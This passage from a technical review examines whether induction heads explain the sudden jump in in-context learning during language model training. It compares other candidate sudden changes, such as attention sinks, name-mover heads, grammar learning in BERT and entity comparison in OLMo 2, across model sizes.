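This is direct evidence that having induction heads causes a large fall in the loss early in training. Most of the benefit disappeared as the ordinary model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens. The onset formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts 38 million tokens for these settings, which is a good result for a formula fitted to other models. After 300 million words, the advantage was only about 1%.

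A model that had induction heads from the start apparently didn't stay ahead, at least on average loss, as it should have if early induction heads made everything else easier to learn. But 300 million words is only about 0.4 billion tokens, far less than Pythia had been trained on when its function vector heads appeared, so a later benefit is possible. Fittschen and colleagues did not measure in-context learning itself, and their model was about a hundredth the size of the largest model from 2022.

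### How far up each claim holds

The evidence for the three claims reaches different sizes, and the answer about finished models depends on what "in-context learning" means.

| Claim | Largest model with a relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The heads form when the score jumps | 13 billion parameters (Olsson and colleagues) | Yes, but with at most one checkpoint in the window |
| The jump depends on learning to copy | 1 billion (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) | Yes, almost entirely |
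| A finished model needs the heads for its score | 7 billion (Yin and Steinhardt) | Yes, but their lead over function vector heads shrinks with size |
| A finished model needs the heads for few-shot learning | 7 billion (Yin and Steinhardt) | Hardly, above 1 billion parameters |

The jump in the in-context learning score therefore looks like a single change in models with a billion parameters, and probably is at 13 billion too, since its size and timing are so similar. Few-shot learning develops separately and more gradually, so the jump does not mark when it appears.

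The evidence lacks an ablation in a large model during the phase change. Researchers could remove the induction heads of Pythia 12B at each of its early public checkpoints and measure how much of the gain from context remains. Removing them as a group takes one test per checkpoint instead of one per head, which avoids most of the computation that deterred Olsson and colleagues. If much of the gain survived, and removing more of the copying heads did not eliminate it, other circuits would have to be contributing to the jump.

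## Whether other sudden changes have been found in large models

Finding other sudden changes in large models would count against the view that induction is a special case. There are now several candidates in models with at least a billion parameters, but for most, the checkpoints are too far apart to show how quickly the change happened.

### What would count as a second case

The case for induction in small models rests on five kinds of evidence, and a rival candidate should have most of them:

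- Most of the change happens within about one doubling of the training text.
- It appears in more than one measure, at least one of them continuous.
- It recurs in models of other sizes or with other random seeds.
- It has a known mechanism, preferably one that researchers have tested by intervening in the model.
- It doesn't coincide with a scheduled change in training, such as a new batch size.

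Measuring duration in doublings of the token count allows late changes to qualify as sudden, because 50 billion tokens is a long time at the start of training but a short one after a trillion. Induction meets this standard in Pythia 14M, where the main rise in the induction score took about three-quarters of a doubling.

A second measure matters because behaviour can change suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops slowly. Barez and colleagues cite grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to solve unfamiliar problems long after it has memorised its training examples. The general solution develops while the network still relies on memorisation.

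*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that, in Pythia and other models, the training step at which a capability appears varies randomly between seeds. It links these appearances to the abrupt learning of attention patterns, which larger models learn sooner on average. This supports the view that there are many sudden changes. Because their timing varies, averaging several runs could make a sudden change look gradual.

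### Grammar in BERT

Apart from induction, the best-documented sudden change occurs in BERT, an older type of model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained the base version (12 layers, about 110 million parameters) three times with different random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps.

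Two things changed during the drop. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatical neighbours, for example by linking a verb to its object. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The team dated each change by finding the step *t* at which a measure *f* accelerates most:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\,\big\{[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\big\}$$

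This compares the gain over the next Δ steps with the gain over the previous Δ. Even a gentle bend has such a point, so the steep fall in the loss is stronger evidence, as is the team's finding that the breaks remained with continuous measures.

They then tested whether the attention pattern mattered by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{hidden words}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

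The sum covers pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ penalises the model for attending to grammatical neighbours. Models trained this way never became good at the harder grammatical judgements. Their loss had an earlier break, at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that they had adopted some other strategy and that one sudden change can prevent another.

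The training schedule doesn't explain the drop, because the learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000 and the length of the training sequences never changed. All five kinds of evidence therefore support the BERT result, but it comes from a small model of a different type. Pythia 1B seems to learn grammar less abruptly. Bayazit and colleagues found that its accuracy on verb forms rose over nearly five doublings of the training text.

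### Attention sinks

Xu also tracked the spread of attention sinks, the heads that mostly attend to the first token. A head counted as one if that token received at least 30 times as much attention as a typical other position, and if no other attention pattern scored higher. The share of such heads grew very differently in the three models Xu studied:

| Training tokens, in billions | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
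|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 80–117 | 46% | 7% | 42% |
| 264–419 | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| 1,350–1,677 | – | 81% | 72% |

In OLMo 1B, the share of attention heads that were attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu called this a sharp phase transition. The model had 19 sinks at the first checkpoint, all in three adjacent layers, and 180 at the second, spread over 14 of its 16 layers.

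Those two checkpoints are 70,000 training steps, or 147 billion tokens, apart. That is about half of Pythia 1B's training run and nearly 60 times the width of the window that Olsson and colleagues reported for induction. The heads could have changed within a few hundred steps or steadily throughout.

The gap between OLMo 1B's checkpoints spans only 1.2 doublings of the token count, and most of the final sinks appeared within it. Measured this way, the evidence for a sudden change is about as good as the evidence for induction in the 13-billion-parameter model of 2022, which also comes from a few widely spaced checkpoints. OLMo 1B gained about 54 percentage points per doubling in this gap, while Pythia 1B gained only about 11 between 6 and 21 billion tokens.

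Counting sinks could also exaggerate the jump. In a text of 256 tokens, a head can count as a sink with only about a tenth of its attention on the first token. If many heads moved slowly towards that level together, the share of sinks would rise quickly as they crossed it. Plotting the average attention on the first token would avoid this problem.

In OLMo 1B, attention sinks clearly developed separately from induction, since the model had its first strong induction heads by 2 billion tokens. To explain the sinks, Xu suggested that a head may attend to the first token when it has nothing useful to contribute, but did not test this or compare the jump in sinks with the training schedule. Xu attributed the gradual rise in OLMoE to its mixture-of-experts architecture, but each model was trained only once, so the difference between them could also be due to chance.

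The timing would be easy to check. If Ai2 saved this model every 1,000 steps, as it did with its first OLMo models, there are about 70 checkpoints inside the gap. Checkpoints at regular intervals are too sparse for studying changes in the first few billion tokens, but they work well for later changes, since 1,000 steps is only 1% of the training completed by step 100,000.

### Name-mover, successor and copy-suppression heads

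Three other kinds of head appear in Pythia at nearly the same time as induction heads. Name-mover heads copy the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Copy-suppression heads find a word earlier in the text that the model is already likely to repeat, and lower its probability.

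Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, name-mover heads emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as the models improve on the task with John and Mary or just before. Copy-suppression heads appear over the same period, but at varying speeds. Successor heads appear at about the same time as induction heads, just as models learn to complete the year in which a war ended.

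The agreement across sizes is impressive, but these curves, like those for induction heads, count only heads already in the circuit. A head that had developed gradually would add its whole score at once when it joined, so the curves could exaggerate how quickly the heads formed. Scoring every head at every checkpoint, including heads outside the circuit, would show whether the heads themselves changed suddenly.

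Even if other parts of the model did change suddenly, some of these changes may be consequences of induction. In the finished circuit, induction heads help detect that "John" has already appeared twice. Another group of heads passes this information to the name-mover heads, which then attend to "Mary". Until the earlier heads work, the name-mover heads can't reliably choose between the names, so they probably can't become useful for this task much before then.

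Copy-suppression heads don't use that signal in Pythia. But a head that discourages repetition is useful only when something else in the model encourages it, and induction heads are an obvious source. The case for independence from induction heads is strongest for successor heads, since going from "Thursday" to "Friday" doesn't require repetition in the text.

Tigges and colleagues thought the shared timing supported Michaud and colleagues' theory that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. All Pythia models train on the same data, so a given skill is equally common for each model. The theory could explain why several heads appear at similar times even if none of them causes the others.

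*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained a model without an incentive to copy. Because that model's induction is weak, it could be used to separate these explanations. If successor heads formed on time in it but name-mover heads formed late or not at all, only the name-mover heads would seem to depend on induction.

Later changes in these heads can also be abrupt. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance remained stable. Neither the loss curve nor a test of the task would reveal this change. However, the model is well below a billion parameters.

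### Comparing France and Brazil

OLMo 2 32B is the largest model with its own candidate for another sudden change. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* examines how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could choose the country it has seen more often, the one in a particular position in the question, or the one that is actually larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training data, so choosing the more frequent country gives the wrong answer.

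To find out which method a model was using, Chan, Huang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to its choices at each checkpoint. In simplified form, the probability that it chooses the first country is

$$P = \sigma\!\left(b + w_n \ln\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of times each country has appeared in training so far, *v* is its true area, and *b* is a preference for the first position, or for the second if negative. The team asked every question in both orders so they could tell a preference for a country from a preference for a position. They then removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices.

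For example, OLMo 2 32B at 84 billion tokens was asked which of two people was born more recently, with each pair presented in both orders. For 72.5% of the pairs, the model named the second person both times. Removing position from the regression lowered its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

The method works less well when two features are correlated. Larger countries tend to appear more often in the data, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. If one of these features is removed from the regression, the other can partly replace it, so both can seem less important than they are. A change in which feature is dominant may then exaggerate a small change in the model.

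On questions about country areas, OLMo 2 models relied first on frequency and then on position. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never moved beyond relying on position. The larger models switched to the correct method, at about 1 trillion training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 400 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one.

The accuracies at each checkpoint don't show a sharp switch. OLMo 2 32B improved fairly steadily over almost two doublings of training tokens, from 60% at 202 billion to 69%, 73%, 78% and finally 82% at 697 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 72% at 504 billion tokens, fell to 62% at 697 billion and returned to 68% at 999 billion. These fluctuations are as large as the improvement we would be looking for, so a sudden change would be hard to detect.

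The frequency phase starts much earlier. The team retrained OLMo 2 1B for its first 1,000 steps and found that frequency was the dominant feature by step 200 on seven of nine tasks. They did not establish whether the later preference for a position depends on induction heads, but they suggested testing this.

Smaller controlled experiments also suggest that the final phase is gradual. The team mixed examples of the task into the training text of 163-million-parameter models. When the examples made up 0.1% of the text, the correct method emerged at around step 2,500 and then strengthened steadily, but it never emerged when they made up 0.01%.

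The gradual rise could still consist of many small jumps. Comparing two countries requires knowing something about both, and if the model learned each country's size suddenly but at a different time, its accuracy across thousands of pairs would climb smoothly. Tracking what the model knows about individual countries during training would help distinguish this from gradual learning.

### Withholding a label

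*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports another late change in OLMo 2. The model copies a label that recurs among the examples in a prompt, but a mature model usually gives none of the labels when each appears only once.

The 1-billion-parameter model could already copy recurring labels at 21 billion training tokens. When tested on 30 prompts where every label was unique, it also gave a label in 19 at that checkpoint, 18 at 315 billion tokens, and 4 at 839 billion. The drop between the last two checkpoints is too large to attribute to chance, but they are 524 billion tokens, or 1.4 doublings, apart.

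The 7-billion-parameter model gave a label on only 5 of 30 such prompts at its first tested checkpoint (42 billion tokens). It must have either learned to withhold labels much earlier than the smaller model or never tended to give them. Either way, the timing is quite different from that of induction, which seems to depend little on model size.

### Plateaus in learning facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birthplace, university and employer. The models quickly learned which answers were common in general, and then their loss stopped improving until they began to learn about particular people. With 100 equally likely university subjects, for example, a model that knows nothing about individuals has a loss of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, when predicting a person's subject.

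To find out what happened during the plateau, the team restarted training with the attention patterns of a partly trained model. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it. Patterns from the beginning of training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they focused on the type of question and gave too little weight to the person's name.

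This is good causal evidence that the model has to develop a recall circuit before it can learn facts efficiently. Induction is similar, in that one part of the circuit can't learn much until another part works. But after the plateau ends, the model learns its facts progressively over a long period. The largest of these models had only 400 million parameters.

Factual recall seems to develop more gradually in a 7-billion-parameter model. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked OLMo-7B's recall of 160 facts during training, mostly between 20 and 838 billion tokens. The model first reached 80% accuracy on questions about places at 104 billion tokens, and on questions about people's names at 293 billion. The number of attention heads contributing to its answers rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, with no single sharp increase.

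These results don't rule out an early plateau. Zucchet and colleagues found that plateaus are shorter when some people appear much more often than others, as they do in ordinary text. A large model might therefore develop its recall circuit early, from the most famous people and places, and later use it for the rest. Hakimi and colleagues started their analysis at 20 billion tokens, when this could already have happened. Ai2 saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B every 2 billion tokens from the start of training, so they or others could look for an earlier plateau.

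### Thresholds in the data mixture

Some sharp changes appear only when researchers compare separately trained models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text in different proportions. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the text, 7% when they made up 30%, and 58% when they made up 45%. The result held for three random seeds, and the validation loss showed a threshold too.

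The team explained this as a competition for limited capacity. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *C* + *AM*<sup>−α</sup>. One more unit of capacity then reduces that loss by α*AM*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. Spending the unit on a fact is worthwhile only if the fact is common enough to reduce the loss by more, which gives a threshold frequency of roughly

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

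Given the measured α of 0.283, making a model ten times as large should lower the threshold by a factor of 19, but in the experiments the factor was about 14. A fact that is slightly too rare for one model to learn can therefore be well above the threshold for a larger one.

This could explain why only the larger OLMo 2 models learned to compare countries. It also shows that an ability can appear suddenly as models get bigger even if no single model acquires it suddenly during training. Gu and colleagues found that long training barely helped models below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model was still close to guessing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

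Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar thresholds, but they were trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. Pythia 6.9B had barely begun to form induction heads after that much text. The theory assumes a model that has finished learning whatever its capacity allows, so the thresholds in these short runs may reflect a limit on learning speed rather than capacity.

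### How close the candidates come

The table compares the candidate changes with the induction-head phase change. "Unclear" in the last column means that the reported evidence doesn't distinguish the change from an effect of the training schedule.

| Candidate | Largest model tested | Narrow window | Several measures | Recurs | Mechanism | Independent of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 13B | Yes in small models, unresolved at 13B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in small models |
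| Grammar in BERT | 0.1B | Yes | Yes | Yes, three seeds | Yes, tested | Yes |
| Attention sinks | 1B active of 7B | At most 1.2 doublings in OLMo 1B | No | No, gradual in two other models | Suggested only | Unclear |
| Name-mover heads | 2.8B | Possibly | Yes | Yes, across sizes | Yes, but uses induction | Unclear |
| Successor heads | 2.8B | Possibly | Yes | Yes, across sizes | Partly known | Unclear |
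| Copy-suppression heads | 2.8B | Varies between sizes | Yes | Yes, across sizes | Yes, but may need copying | Unclear |
| Correct entity comparison | 32B | No | Yes | At 13B and 32B | Unknown | Unclear |
| Withholding a label | 7B | At most 1.4 doublings at 1B | No | Not shown | Partly known | Unclear |
| Factual recall | 7B | Gradual after a plateau | Yes | Plateau only in small models | Yes, tested in small models | Yes in small models |
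| Data-mixture threshold | 6.9B | Not a change during training | Yes | Yes | Theory only | Does not apply |

In models with at least a billion parameters, the closest parallel to the induction-head phase change is the appearance of name-mover heads. These heads recur across model sizes, and their appearance coincides with a new ability. However, it is unclear whether they are separate from induction, and the speed at which each head formed has not been measured. Successor heads are more likely to be independent of induction, but their speed of formation has not been measured either.

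Attention sinks in OLMo 1B are the best candidate for a sudden change well after induction heads form. The evidence for them lacks a continuous measure, a tested mechanism and a second model that changes as sharply. Of the candidates, entity comparison was studied in the largest model, but its final phase develops too slowly to be comparable.
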